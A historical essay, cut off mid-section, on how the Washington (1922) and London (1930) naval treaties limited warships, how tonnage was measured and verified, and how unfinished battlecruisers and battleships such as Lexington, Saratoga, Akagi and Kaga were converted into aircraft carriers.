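# How the Washington and London Naval Treaties Redirected Military Innovation

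## The naval race and the treaties that interrupted it

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the number, size and guns of the main naval powers' warships. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the first. According to the scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, it was the first naval disarmament treaty that in practice limited both the total tonnage and the quality of the great powers' largest warships. It halted a battleship race between three countries that had just fought on the same side in the First World War, and with later extensions it lasted until the end of 1936. The navies kept building in those years, largely in classes of ship that the treaties limited less or not at all. How far the treaties caused that shift is still disputed.

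### The ships

Around 1920 naval officers measured a fleet by its battleships, which carried the heaviest guns and thickest armour and were built to sink other battleships. Battlecruisers had guns of the same size but less armour and more speed, so that they could scout in force and run down weaker ships. Both types were called capital ships, and most of the bargaining at Washington was about them. Cruisers were smaller, long-range ships that scouted for the battle fleet and guarded or hunted merchant shipping. Destroyers were small, fast torpedo craft that screened the larger ships and attacked the enemy's. Submarines fired torpedoes from under water, and German ones had sunk so many merchant ships in the war that the British delegation came to Washington hoping to abolish the type. Aircraft carriers launched and recovered aeroplanes on a flat deck, mainly to scout and to report where the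 fleet's shells fell. They were so new that the treaty classed every carrier then afloat or under construction as experimental (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

### Three building programmes

The American programme came first. During the war President Woodrow Wilson called for "incomparably the greatest navy in the world". The 1916 programme provided for ten battleships and six battlecruisers, according to The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*. By November 1921 the shipyards had finished one of the sixteen ships. Some of the others were more than 60 per cent complete, and the government had spent over $330 million on the unfinished fifteen, according to the speech and proposal in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*.

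Wilson kept the programme going after the armistice, arguing that a country outside the League of Nations would have to arm itself. Warren Harding, who succeeded him in 1921, at first meant to finish the ships. The United States could afford a race better than anyone else, but Congress was unwilling to pay for one. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Congress voted overwhelmingly for a resolution by Senator William Borah of Idaho calling on the president to invite Britain and Japan to talks on cutting naval spending. Harding sent the invitations but had little faith in the outcome. Henry Cabot Lodge, who headed the Senate's foreign relations committee, did not believe that either country would accept an American offer, but thought that a refusal would at least put the blame on them. A month before the conference, Harding told a friendly journalist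 off the record that the United States would race if the others would not agree. A refusal by Britain or Japan would also give him a much better case for getting the money from Congress.

The Japanese navy responded to the American ships with the "eight-eight fleet", a plan dating from 1907 for eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers. Japan's naval budget rose from about ¥85 million in 1915 to about ¥484 million in 1921, when it took almost a third of all national spending and the economy shrank by more than 8 per cent. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, designed the plan and was also the first to see that it would not be carried out. He admitted to a parliamentary budget committee in February 1919 that Japan was "simply not up to" a contest with the United States, according to Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994),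 but parliament still approved the full programme in 1920.

Britain had come out of the war with the world's strongest navy and a weak economy. It faced revolts in Ireland and India, had troops fighting in Egypt and Afghanistan, and relied in the Pacific on an alliance with Japan that was due for renewal. The Admiralty planned to build four very large battlecruisers, followed by battleships. The American documents call the planned battlecruisers "new Hoods", after the existing *Hood*. Admiral David Beatty, the navy's professional head, vowed to resign rather than surrender supremacy at sea to the United States.

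David Lloyd George, the prime minister, shared the sentiment but feared the cost. In December 1920 he told his colleagues that a decision to compete with the United States would be the biggest they had taken since 1914, and conceivably bigger than that one. Britain would be racing against the richest country in the world, which might also demand harsh terms for the repayment of British war debts, and the last such race had preceded a war with Germany. Then output fell by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and even newspapers that normally supported naval spending turned against it. Lloyd George also believed that the battleship's day was over and that naval construction was "in a fluid state". He was therefore inclined to spend less on battleships, and perhaps more on something else, before any treaty obliged him to.

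### Hughes's proposal

The conference opened on 12 November 1921 with a welcome from Harding. Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, then surprised the delegates, who had expected more courtesies, by presenting a plan that named the ships to scrap and the ships to keep.

Hughes was so specific because the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had taken up arms limitation and produced only resolutions that governments ought to study the matter. He told the delegates that this was no longer enough. He thought governments could not slow a race by agreeing on its terms, since "one program inevitably leads to another", so they had to stop it. He proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan abandon every capital ship they were building or planning, scrap many of their older ones, and lay down no replacements for ten years. France and Italy, whose navies the war had left in an abnormal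 state, could wait until the three largest powers had settled.

The Spectator (1921) put the number of ships to be scrapped at 66. The lists in the American proposal total 70, including the four "new Hoods", which the British had spent money on but not yet begun to build. Under the proposal, the United States would have kept 18 capital ships, Britain 22 and Japan 10.

The General Board, a committee of senior officers that advised the US Navy on fleet policy and set the requirements for ship designs, had recommended that the three powers keep completing capital ships until their fleets were about twice the size that Hughes proposed. Braisted (1991) recounts in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* that Hughes set this advice aside, despite the Board's protests, and worked out the "stop now" plan with the help of Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy,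 and Captain William Pratt, a Board member more open to limits than his colleagues.

Hughes also wanted to limit cruisers, destroyers, submarines and carriers in the same proportions as capital ships. He left out aircraft because a navy could easily adapt commercial planes, so a limit on naval planes would mean little.

### Sixty per cent, and a freeze on bases

The proposal set the three battle fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3, giving Japan 60 per cent of American strength. Hughes based the ratio on the strength each country already had rather than on what it needed. In a telegram to the American ambassador in Tokyo, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he argued that a ratio based on national needs would restart the competition, since each government could plead needs of its own. He added that Japan's existing strength was closer to 50 per cent of America's than to 60.

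That rule was less neutral than it sounds, because it depended on what counted as existing. Hughes counted the work already done on unfinished ships, and the United States had fifteen of them. Naval officers from the three countries checked the calculations and found no important difference over the figures, but they disagreed about whether to include ships under construction. Hughes explained this to the French ambassador on 5 December, in a conversation recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921).

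Japanese naval officers had wanted a fleet 70 per cent the size of the American one since 1907, because they assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the defender. At 70 per cent, the American advantage would be 1.43 to 1, which was too small. At 60 per cent, it would be 1.67 to 1, which was enough. American officers made a similar calculation with War Plan Orange in mind, the US Navy's plan for a war against Japan across the Pacific. Braisted reports that they insisted on a fleet at least one and two-thirds the size of Japan's. The Japanese knew a fair amount about the American plan. According to Asada, they had obtained a copy of a confidential American plan for a transpacific offensive in October 1920. Both navies therefore saw the ten percentage points as likely to decide a war between them.

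Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer gives several related reasons why Katō Tomosaburō accepted the 60 percent ratio. Katō had concluded from the world war that armaments were worth little without the industry and commerce to sustain them, so Japan should keep its peacetime navy in proportion to its national strength. He knew a continued race would ruin the country's finances. He thought the essence of national defence was avoiding war with the United States through diplomacy, so good relations mattered more than a few battleships. He also considered the question of American bases in the Philippines and Guam more important to Pacific strategy than the ratio.

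Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji (no relation), the delegation's chief naval expert, began from the same fact of American industrial power and drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that a country so rich could turn its factories to war once the fighting started, so it could make do with a modest fleet in peacetime. Japan lacked that capacity and needed its ships ready on the first day, when a quick victory was still possible. If one takes the war as given, this may have been the better of the two arguments. But it did not account for how a large Japanese programme would affect the number of ships the Americans built in the meantime and the likelihood of war.

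The elder Katō still had to win support at home for the 60 per cent ratio. According to minutes from early December 1921, which a State Department official quoted fifteen years later (Pell, in *Memorandum of Conversation*), he was unusually frank in asking Hughes and Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, for help. He said he did not know how to justify the concession to the Japanese public, and that it would be even harder if he had to scrap the *Mutsu*, a battleship that had just entered service. News of American fortifications in the Pacific always caused alarm in Japan, he said, and a promise to build no more of them at Guam, in the Philippines or in Hawaii would help him. In return, Japan would leave Formosa and some smaller islands unfortified.

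Hughes had suggested a looser arrangement, under which either country could fortify its islands after giving notice and the other could then leave the naval agreement. He would consider Katō's version only if Japan also accepted the naval limits and joined a Four-Power Treaty on the Pacific with the United States, Britain and France. That treaty would replace the Anglo-Japanese alliance, which worried American officers because they might have to fight both navies at once. The Japanese cabinet agreed. Warren reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* that Foreign Minister Uchida had taken the ratio away from the naval experts and was treating it as part of a general settlement.

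On 15 December the three powers agreed on the 5:5:3 ratio (The Spectator, 1921). Japan kept the *Mutsu*. To balance it, the United States could keep two more new battleships and Britain could build two. The freeze on bases became Article XIX of the treaty. It covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and a list of Japanese islands, but not Hawaii, so Katō got less than he had asked for.

Each side gave up something it did not much expect to get. The elder Katō doubted that Japan could pay for a fleet at 70 per cent of a growing American one. According to The National Interest, Hughes believed that Congress would never fund major bases at Guam and in the Philippines in peacetime. The General Board still considered giving up the bases a real loss, because a fleet heading to the western Pacific would need those harbours. On the day Japan accepted the terms, the younger Katō was in tears and shouted,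 "As far as I am concerned, war with America starts now." The elder Katō, the one man who could control the treaty's opponents in the Japanese navy, died in August 1923.

### From Washington to expiry

The finished treaty capped total tonnage only for capital ships and carriers. Hughes's proposed caps on the other classes failed because the British wanted many cruisers to protect the empire's trade routes and the French wanted submarines. The negotiators limited the size of each cruiser and its guns, but not the number of cruisers. By 1927 the British Empire had thirteen cruisers of the largest permitted type under construction and Japan had eight under construction or planned, while the United States had laid down two.

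At Geneva in 1927, the American, British and Japanese governments tried to extend the ratio to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The American delegation wanted a low total tonnage that it could use for large cruisers with enough range for the Pacific. The British said they needed seventy or more cruisers, most of them smaller. Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's authority on arms limitation, calculated that this meant double the tonnage the General Board had recommended. Jones was, in his own words, "entirely outraged", and relations became so bad that the head of the American delegation threatened to walk out. The British and Americans returned to serious negotiation two years later, helped by the idea of a "yardstick" for comparing large cruisers with small ones, and reached agreement in London in 1930.

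| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 February 1922 | Five governments sign the Washington treaty, which takes effect on 17 August 1923. |
| 20 June to 4 August 1927 | The Geneva conference fails over cruisers. |
| 22 April 1930 | In London the United States, Britain and Japan accept limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and the pause in battleship building continues. |
| 29 December 1934 | Japan gives the required two years' notice that it will leave the Washington treaty. |
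| 25 March 1936 | The United States, Britain and France sign a second London treaty, without Japan or Italy. |
| 31 December 1936 | The Washington treaty and the tonnage limits of 1930 expire. |

The treaties' effect on the naval race is hard to establish. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that arms control typically ratifies decisions that governments have already made. The Washington bargain gives that view some support, since Katō had given up on the eight-eight fleet, and Hughes on the Pacific bases, before they negotiated. The fifteen unfinished American ships fit it less well, because Harding wanted at least the six battlecruisers and had a plan for getting them without a treaty.

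Ernest May, in the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, recalls that the political scientist Hedley Bull warned American and Soviet negotiators in the 1970s that the treaties' limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on alternatives, especially carriers and submarines, and that limits on intercontinental missiles could have a similar effect. If Bull was right, the admirals of the 1920s and 1930s carried on the same contest with different weapons, some of which may have been better than the battleships they would otherwise have bought. But navies had begun experimenting with carriers and submarines before 1922, and might have developed them at the same pace without a treaty. Did the limits stop the competition, move it elsewhere, or improve what the navies built?

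## What was limited and how it was measured

After 1922, navies faced two kinds of limit on what they could build. Quantitative limits capped a navy's total tonnage or number of ships in a category, while qualitative limits capped the size or guns of any single ship. Both applied to capital ships and aircraft carriers, but only qualitative limits applied to other warships. The figures below come from the official British print, HM Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924).

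| | US and British Empire, each | Japan | France and Italy, each | Largest ship | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 tons | 315,000 tons | 175,000 tons | 35,000 tons | 16 inches |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 tons | 81,000 tons | 60,000 tons | 27,000 tons, or 33,000 for up to two ships | 8 inches |
| Other warships | no cap | no cap | no cap | 10,000 tons | 8 inches |

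In *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922), told his government that the treaty did not restrict even the size of destroyers and submarines. This is slightly wrong, because the limits in the bottom row of the table applied to every "vessel of war". Nobody wanted a submarine as large as the 10,000-ton limit, but France did launch a submarine with 8-inch guns, the largest allowed.

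The capital-ship tonnage limits equal fifteen ships of the largest permitted size each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. Some later accounts give 500,000 tons for the United States and 300,000 for Japan. Those figures are from Hughes's opening proposal, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on the naval history blog Naval Gazing. Negotiators raised them as part of the deal over the *Mutsu*.

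The Washington treaty's tonnage totals were ceilings on "replacement tonnage", meaning the fleets that would exist once new ships had replaced all the old ones, which the treaty scheduled for 1942. They do not describe the fleets of 1922. Until the replacements were complete, each navy kept the ships named on its list. As Salmond reported, Britain's 22 came to 580,450 tons, well over its eventual ceiling, while America's 18 came to 500,650 and Japan's ten to 301,320. Apart from the new ships that balanced the *Mutsu*, none of the three could lay down a capital ship before November 1931, and the London treaty then extended the pause until the Washington treaty expired. The ship lists and the building pause therefore limited these three battle fleets, rather than the better-known tonnage ceilings.

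### Standard displacement

A limit in tons is of little use unless every navy weighs ships the same way. A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside when afloat, which equals the ship's own weight. A large warship's displacement changes by thousands of tons as it takes on and burns fuel, and before 1922 each navy had its own rule about how much of the load to include.

One obvious method was to weigh every ship with a fixed fraction of its fuel and stores on board. According to Naval Gazing, the Americans objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific, while an Italian ship might never leave the Mediterranean. Suppose both countries build a 10,000-ton cruiser, and the American one needs 3,000 tons of oil and the Italian one 1,000. If all the fuel counts, the Americans have 7,000 tons left for the hull, engines, armour and guns, and the Italians have 9,000. If no fuel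 counts, both have 10,000. The American ship is still at a disadvantage because bigger tanks need a bigger hull, but the disadvantage is much smaller.

The delegates settled on standard displacement. The treaty text defines this as the weight of the finished ship with its engines, full crew, guns and ammunition, provisions, fresh water for the crew, and all the stores "intended to be carried in war". Harding and Hughes also includes this definition. It excludes fuel and reserve feed water, which is spare water for the boilers. The ton is the British one of 2,240 pounds, or 1,016 kilograms.

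The *Pensacola*, the first American cruiser built to the treaty, had a standard displacement of 9,100 tons and a full-load displacement of 11,512. The difference of 2,412 tons, mostly fuel, was more than a quarter of the standard displacement. A cruiser could therefore put to sea weighing well over 10,000 tons and still comply with the treaty.

The new measure also gave lower tonnages than the old British one. According to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, the First Lord of the Admiralty gave Parliament both figures for two ships. The battleship *Nelson* was 33,500 tons by the treaty's measure and 34,600 by the old one. The cruiser *Suffolk* was 10,000 tons by the treaty's measure and 11,200 by the old one, which would have put it 12 per cent over the limit.

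Ships already complete in 1922 kept their old national tonnage ratings, so the British Navy List gave standard displacement only for ships finished after the treaty, as a minister explained in Hansard (1929). The tonnages of the retained fleets were therefore measured differently from the treaty's ceilings and can be compared with them only approximately.

### Why navies built to the maximum

The negotiators took the 10,000-ton limit from the British *Hawkins* class, according to Naval Gazing. The Admiralty's 1915 design for these large cruisers would have measured about 9,000 tons by the treaty's standard. Later additions brought the four ships to between 9,770 and 9,996 tons, according to the First Lord's figures in Hansard.

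The 10,000-ton limit, which fitted the biggest British cruisers, became the usual size for new ones. A cruiser of 10,500 tons would have counted as a capital ship, so its owner could not have laid it down before 1931, would have had to count it against the capital-ship allowance, and might have had to send it against battleships of 35,000 tons. A cruiser of 7,000 tons was legal but risked meeting a stronger one of 10,000 tons. Building smaller cruisers did not entitle a navy to build more of them, because the treaty did not cap total cruiser tonnage. The main reason to build smaller was that cheaper ships let a navy buy more with the same money. Pen & Sword's *Warships After Washington* describes the result as a competition in cruisers of the maximum size, armed with 8-inch guns.

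The limit on total tonnage gave navies a reason to build smaller capital ships. Japan's 315,000 tons would cover either nine ships of 35,000 tons or twelve of 26,250. But the treaty's drafters had already assumed that each new ship would be the maximum size. A note to Japan's replacement table, on the online archive ibiblio, states that each letter stands for one ship of 35,000 tons. France and Italy could choose how many ships to build within their totals.

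Ships designed to the maximum weight sometimes came out under it. The *Nelson*, nominally a 35,000-ton ship, was 1,500 tons lighter. Designers could only estimate a ship's weight before it was finished, so careful designers left a margin.

The treaty definitions also left some ships unlimited. The Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so navies could build any number of smaller ones without counting them against the carrier total. The London treaty of 1930 closed this gap by redefining a carrier as a ship built solely to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement", according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. But it also introduced new exemptions. It exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons from all limits. Those of up to 2,000 tons were also exempt if they had no torpedoes, no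 gun above 6.1 inches, no more than four guns above 3 inches, and a designed speed of no more than 20 knots, which gave designers of 2,000-ton escorts a good reason not to exceed that speed.

The 1922 treaty did not limit tankers, transports or repair ships of any size, unless they were built to fight. It did not limit aircraft either. This worried Salmond, who noted that the treaty restricted the battleship but "leaves unrestricted the growth of the most formidable enemy" it might have to face.

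### Substitution, loopholes, cheating and breakout

Maurer, in Goldstein and Maurer, finds considerable merit in arguments like Bull's that the competition moved into other ships. A navy that builds something else because of a treaty may be doing any of several things, only some of them dishonest. For example, a treaty member might order a cruiser in 1925 and declare it at 10,000 tons, with 8-inch guns.

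If the declaration is true, and the government ordered the cruiser because it could not have a battleship, the order was an example of substitution, which means moving money and design effort from a weapon the treaties limited to one with looser limits or none.

Suppose a cruiser carries 8-inch guns, but its mountings are strong enough for a dockyard to fit 11-inch guns in a few weeks. The cruiser complies with the treaty, which limited the guns a ship carried. Such a design is a loophole, meaning a design or programme that keeps to the wording of a limit while defeating its purpose. The drafters had anticipated this for merchant ships. Article XIV banned any peacetime preparation of those ships for guns, beyond stiffening the decks for 6-inch guns, but the treaty had no such ban for warships.

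If the cruiser really weighs 12,000 standard tons, the government is cheating, which means breaking a limit while claiming to observe it.

Finally, suppose the government gives two years' notice, waits for the treaty to end, and then fits 11-inch guns to this cruiser and a dozen others. This is breakout, a rapid build-up beyond the limits after leaving a treaty. The refit is legal, though the government may have spent years preparing for it while still bound by the treaty.

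One ship can fit more than one description. The cruiser's strong mountings exploit a loophole in 1925, and they are also preparation for breakout if the larger guns are already in a warehouse. A foreign officer looking at the ship from the quayside could not tell whether those guns existed.

Substitution and loopholes can also be hard to separate. A navy that builds twenty legal cruisers to do the work of battleships has arguably defeated the treaty's purpose, stated in its preamble as keeping the peace and reducing "the burdens of competition in armament". But the negotiators knowingly left cruiser numbers open after failing to agree on a cap. It seems fairer to reserve "loophole" for gaps they would have closed had they noticed them, such as the one for small carriers.

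### Scrapping and reporting

The most detailed rules were about destroying ships. A navy had to sink each ship it gave up, break it up, or convert it into a target, and it could keep only one capital ship as a target at a time. Within six months of the treaty's coming into force, it had to remove or destroy the guns, the revolving parts of the turrets, the range-finders, the ammunition, the torpedoes and the radio. It also had to remove either the main engines, or both the conning tower and all the side armour. It then had another year to finish disposing of the ship. A government could not secretly reverse this work, and foreigners could see much of it from outside the dockyard.

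Other articles stopped members from using foreign navies to get round the limits. Members could not sell or give away warships, and their shipyards could not build oversized ships for other countries.

Each government had to tell the others when it authorised a new capital ship or carrier, when it laid the keel and when it finished the work. It also had to report the ship's standard displacement, length, beam and draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline). The British sent their first details through their embassies in February 1923, before the treaty was in force, and the prime minister later saw no need to publish the text, according to Hansard (1924). Members did not have to report cruisers they built for themselves until the London treaty, which required similar details within a month of laying the keel and again within a month of completion.

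Nobody had the right to check compliance with these limits. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of the arms agreements between the wars, found no sign that the naval negotiators had considered an inspection body. The negotiators relied on good faith and on the understanding that if one member was found to have broken the treaty, the others were no longer bound by it. In 1930, Greece and Turkey, whose ships and coasts were too different for a ratio, promised each other only six months' notice of any new warship.

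The same study concluded that stricter supervision did not seem to produce better compliance, and that whether a country had negotiated the terms or had them imposed on it seemed to matter more. But the victors of 1918 sent the most inspectors to Germany, which had the most reason to evade the terms, so Germany's poor record does not show that inspectors were useless.

### Counting hulls and weighing them

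Naval attachés could count battleships without any help from a treaty, because the ships took years to build in shipyards that thousands of people worked in or walked past, and then regularly entered and left harbours. A ship's weight was harder to determine.

An observer could not reliably tell from a cruiser's dimensions and draught whether it met the 10,000-ton limit. A cruiser 600 feet long and 65 feet wide at the waterline, with a draught of 18 feet, has an underwater hull that fits in a box of 702,000 cubic feet. A fast cruiser is narrow at the ends and fills perhaps half of that box, so it displaces about 351,000 cubic feet of water. At 35 cubic feet of seawater to the ton, it weighs about 10,000 tons, but an observer who thought the hull filled 55 per cent of the box would get 11,000. Each extra foot of draught adds roughly 780 tons, so 2,000 tons of oil would make the ship float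 about two and a half feet deeper. A legal cruiser with full tanks would therefore sit at the same depth as an illegal 12,000-ton one with the same hull and empty tanks. Observers could not wait to see a ship in its standard condition, with a full crew and full magazines but no fuel, because no navy sends a ship to sea that way.

Even honest navies may have calculated standard displacement differently. In Hansard (1931), Commander Bellairs, a member of Parliament, asked what other countries included in the figure. The Admiralty allowed 320 pounds for each man and his belongings, but did not know what other navies allowed, or how many days' provisions and rounds per gun they counted. It still had "no reason to suppose" that any of them left out the full war equipment.

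These differences were probably small. For a crew of 700, the British allowance comes to 100 tons, and a navy that allowed 240 pounds a man would save 25 tons. Not counting 50 rounds for each of eight guns, at 350 pounds a round, would save about 60 tons. Each saving is less than 1 per cent of a 10,000-ton cruiser, so an excess of thousands of tons would need another explanation.

In the comments under its article, Naval Gazing guesses that a navy could report a false draught and hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent before the cheating became increasingly obvious. On the cruiser above, that would be nearly four feet of draught, which seems a lot to hide unless the hull was also longer or wider than declared.

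## Turning unfinished capital ships into carriers

Article IX of the Washington treaty let each navy take two capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap and complete them as aircraft carriers. The United States did this with the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan with the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. These four were still the largest carriers in the world in 1941, and the treaty often gets the credit for them.

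### Article IX

Article IX let each power build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons instead of the usual 27,000. According to the treaty text in Harding and Hughes, both had to fit within the power's total carrier tonnage. "In order to effect economy", it could convert any two ships, finished or unfinished, that were due for scrapping. Article XIII banned turning any other condemned ship back into a warship. A carrier above 27,000 tons with any gun larger than 6 inches could have only eight guns in all, not counting anti-aircraft guns and those of 5 inches or less. Smaller carriers could have ten.

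The Washington Treaty let each navy build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons and separately let it reuse hulls for them. A navy could therefore have built both ships from scratch, although a U.S. Navy history page mistakenly describes 33,000 tons as the limit for converted ships.

The negotiators probably meant to encourage conversions, although the same page suggests the treaty did so by accident. The clause mentions conversions, and the Americans wrote it with particular ships in mind. *Sizing the Carriers* (Tangredi 2021), a history of the debate over carrier size, reports that the US Navy had already picked two unfinished battlecruisers and expected them to weigh about 33,000 tons as carriers, so the conference agreed to that figure. Theodore Roosevelt Jr. proposed the exception. Tangredi gives much of the credit to Rear Admiral William Moffett, who advised the American delegation and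 ran the navy's new Bureau of Aeronautics.

### *Lexington* and *Saratoga*

The US Navy had six battlecruisers under construction and chose the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* for conversion because they were the furthest along, though neither was close to finished. Builders laid down the *Lexington* in January 1921 and did not launch it until October 1925. By 1922 the navy had spent about $6.7 million on each hull.

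As battlecruisers, the ships would have weighed 43,500 tons, carried eight 16-inch guns and steamed at 33 knots. The designers kept the hull, the 180,000-horsepower engines and a belt of side armour 5 to 7 inches thick. They replaced the 16-inch turrets and the heavy armour around them with a 424-foot hangar, two aircraft lifts, an 866-foot wooden flight deck and eight 8-inch guns in four small turrets. The funnel, bridge and turrets stood along the right-hand edge of the deck, in a group called an island.

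The first drawing of the conversion is dated 18 February 1922. That was twelve days after the treaty's signature and one day after the General Board issued its requirements, according to the Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2* (2008). The designers worked so quickly because they had spent the previous year designing a large new carrier. MacDonald, in *Langley, Lex and Sara*, reports that they reused much of that work. For example, they had already decided to include an island, after wind-tunnel tests in 1921 showed that a ship without a tall funnel would draw smoke across its flight deck.

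They knew much less about how to arrange the aircraft. MacDonald quotes a draftsman, Ernest Perham, who said there had been "absolutely neither data nor precedent to work on". By October 1922 Perham's office had drawn eighteen hangar layouts, all still in pencil. The only guidance on numbers was a general feeling that the ship should carry about 100 planes.

Moffett's bureau and the General Board disagreed about the guns. The bureau wanted 6-inch guns instead of 8-inch ones, and no anti-aircraft guns, since the carrier's own planes could defend it. The Board replied that planes were useless at night and might be away on an attack when the enemy arrived. It also pointed out that removing guns that proved unnecessary would be cheap, while adding them later would be slow and expensive. This was sensible reasoning, given how little anyone knew about fighting with carriers.

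Even without the big turrets, the ships displaced about 36,000 tons, and the Americans relied on a debatable reading of another clause to justify exceeding 33,000. The designers could have saved weight by halving the engine power, but they rejected this because they expected it to make the ships about seven knots slower. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so half the power gives about 79 per cent of the speed, or 26 knots instead of 33.

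### Whether the conversions saved money

Before work began, the navy estimated that finishing a battlecruiser hull as a carrier would cost $22.4 million, about 17 per cent less than the $27.1 million for a new carrier. The conversion figure leaves out the $6.7 million already spent, which would bring the total to $29.1 million. The navy could not recover that money whichever option it chose, so it was not relevant to the decision in 1922.

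The final bills were much higher. MacDonald gives $43.9 million for the *Saratoga* and $46.0 million for the *Lexington*. Tangredi puts the overrun at 90 per cent, which is close to the difference between these totals and the $22.4 million estimate. If the totals include money spent before 1922, they should be compared with $29.1 million, and the overrun falls to about 54 per cent. Either way, the overrun was several times the expected saving. Nobody in the United States had yet built a large carrier, so a new one might have gone over budget too, and it is impossible to say whether the conversions were cheaper in the end.

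Conversion looks less economical in Japan's case. The navy had budgeted ¥24.7 million to complete the *Akagi* as a battlecruiser and had spent about ¥8 million when work stopped. Parliament then voted another ¥90 million to finish two ships as carriers, bringing the total to about ¥53 million each. If these figures are comparable, completing the *Akagi* as a carrier more than doubled her cost.

### What aviators got

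Until late 1927 the US Navy's only carrier was the *Langley*, a converted coal ship with a top speed of 14 knots and a flight deck of 534 by 64 feet. The *Lexington*'s deck had well over twice the area, and its designers planned for 78 aircraft.

Speed matters to a carrier because aircraft take off and land into the wind, and a moving ship makes its own wind. On a calm day, a plane that must fly at 50 knots to stay in the air approaches the deck of the *Langley* at 36 knots when the ship is steaming at its full speed of 14 knots. If it lands on the *Lexington* at 33 knots, the approach speed falls to 17 knots. The energy the arresting wires must absorb increases with the square of the approach speed, so it is more than four times as great on the *Langley*. A fast carrier can therefore handle heavier planes. It can also turn into the wind to launch them and then catch up with the fleet.

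The size of the ships mattered even more as aircraft grew. According to Tangredi, the ships' large hulls and decks let them take each new generation of planes without constant rebuilding.

The conversions were still worse in several ways than a new carrier of similar size would have been. In the navy's comparison, the converted ship had 16 per cent less hangar space, was half a knot slower and carried less emergency fuel. Its hull also narrowed towards the stern, so landing pilots had a narrower deck to aim at. But it had better protection against torpedoes and more room for bombs, and its rear lift was 28 feet further forward, which left more space for landing.

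### *Akagi*, *Kaga* and the earthquake

Japan chose to convert two battlecruisers, the *Amagi* and *Akagi*, both laid down in December 1920. The Great Kantō earthquake struck on 1 September 1923, while the *Amagi* was still on the slipway at Yokosuka, and damaged the hull so badly that it was not worth repairing.

The navy replaced the earthquake-damaged *Amagi* with the *Kaga*, a battleship launched five days after the Washington conference opened and later condemned to scrapping. Article IX allowed this because it let each power convert any two of its condemned ships into carriers. The treaty had come into force only two weeks before the earthquake, and Japan had until February 1924 to make its condemned ships unfit for war. If the earthquake had struck a year later, there might have been no suitable hull left.

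The designers took the main turrets off both the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. The *Akagi*'s original design had five, each weighing about 1,000 tons, so they accounted for most of the roughly 7,000 tons the ship lost. The designers also cut its side armour from 10 inches to 6. The *Akagi* reached 32.5 knots on trials. The *Kaga*, which had a battleship's shorter hull and weaker engines, reached only 27.5 knots.

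The *Akagi* and *Kaga* both had three flight decks, one above another, so that planes could take off from the lower two while others landed on top. The middle deck was only 15 metres long, so few planes could use it. The *Kaga* also had ducts that carried its smoke along both sides to the stern, where the hot gas disturbed aircraft coming in to land. The ducts also made the nearby crew quarters almost uninhabitable. In the 1930s the navy rebuilt both ships with a single long flight deck. The *Kaga*'s capacity rose from 60 aircraft to 90, including spares, and the *Akagi*'s from 60 to 86.

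These were mostly mistakes of inexperience, and a new ship designed in 1923 might have had them too. But the *Kaga*'s low speed resulted from the conversion, because the navy had wanted a battlecruiser hull and had to use what was left.

### The British and French ships

The *Courageous* and *Glorious* were fast, thinly armoured British ships with four 15-inch guns each, finished during the First World War. Their guns made them capital ships under the treaty, and neither was on the list of those Britain could keep. The Admiralty began converting them into carriers in 1924. Tangredi says the conversion clause was of no advantage to the Royal Navy because it had almost reached its limit on total carrier tonnage, but these two conversions are hard to reconcile with this claim.

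France began the *Béarn* as a battleship in 1914 and finished it as a carrier in 1927. It may not have needed Article IX to convert the ship, because Article II, which ordered the scrapping, covered only American, British and Japanese ships, and the *Béarn* was well under 27,000 tons. The *Béarn* was a poor carrier because it was only as fast as a battleship.

| Carrier | Begun as | Completed as a carrier | Official standard tons | Speed in knots | Aircraft |
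|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington*, *Saratoga* | battlecruisers | 1927 | 33,000 | 33 to 34 | 78 |
| *Akagi* | battlecruiser | 1927 | 26,900 | 32.5 | 60 |
| *Kaga* | battleship | 1928 | 26,900 | 27.5 | 60 |
| *Courageous*, *Glorious* | large light cruisers | 1928, 1930 | about 22,500 | about 30 | 48 |
| *Béarn* | battleship | 1927 | about 22,000 | 21.5 | about 40 |

### Did the treaty create the large carriers?

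Tangredi opens by claiming that an arms-control treaty, ironically, set the US Navy on course for a fleet of large, fast carriers. The strongest form of this claim is true only if the hulls would otherwise have become battlecruisers, no government would otherwise have paid for carriers of this size, and the conversions were better than anything the navies would have designed themselves.

Without the treaty, the hulls would probably have become battlecruisers. President Harding wanted the six American ones, and work on them continued until the treaty. In Japan, a shipyard laid the keel of another battlecruiser on 19 December 1921, four days after the government accepted the 5:5:3 ratio.

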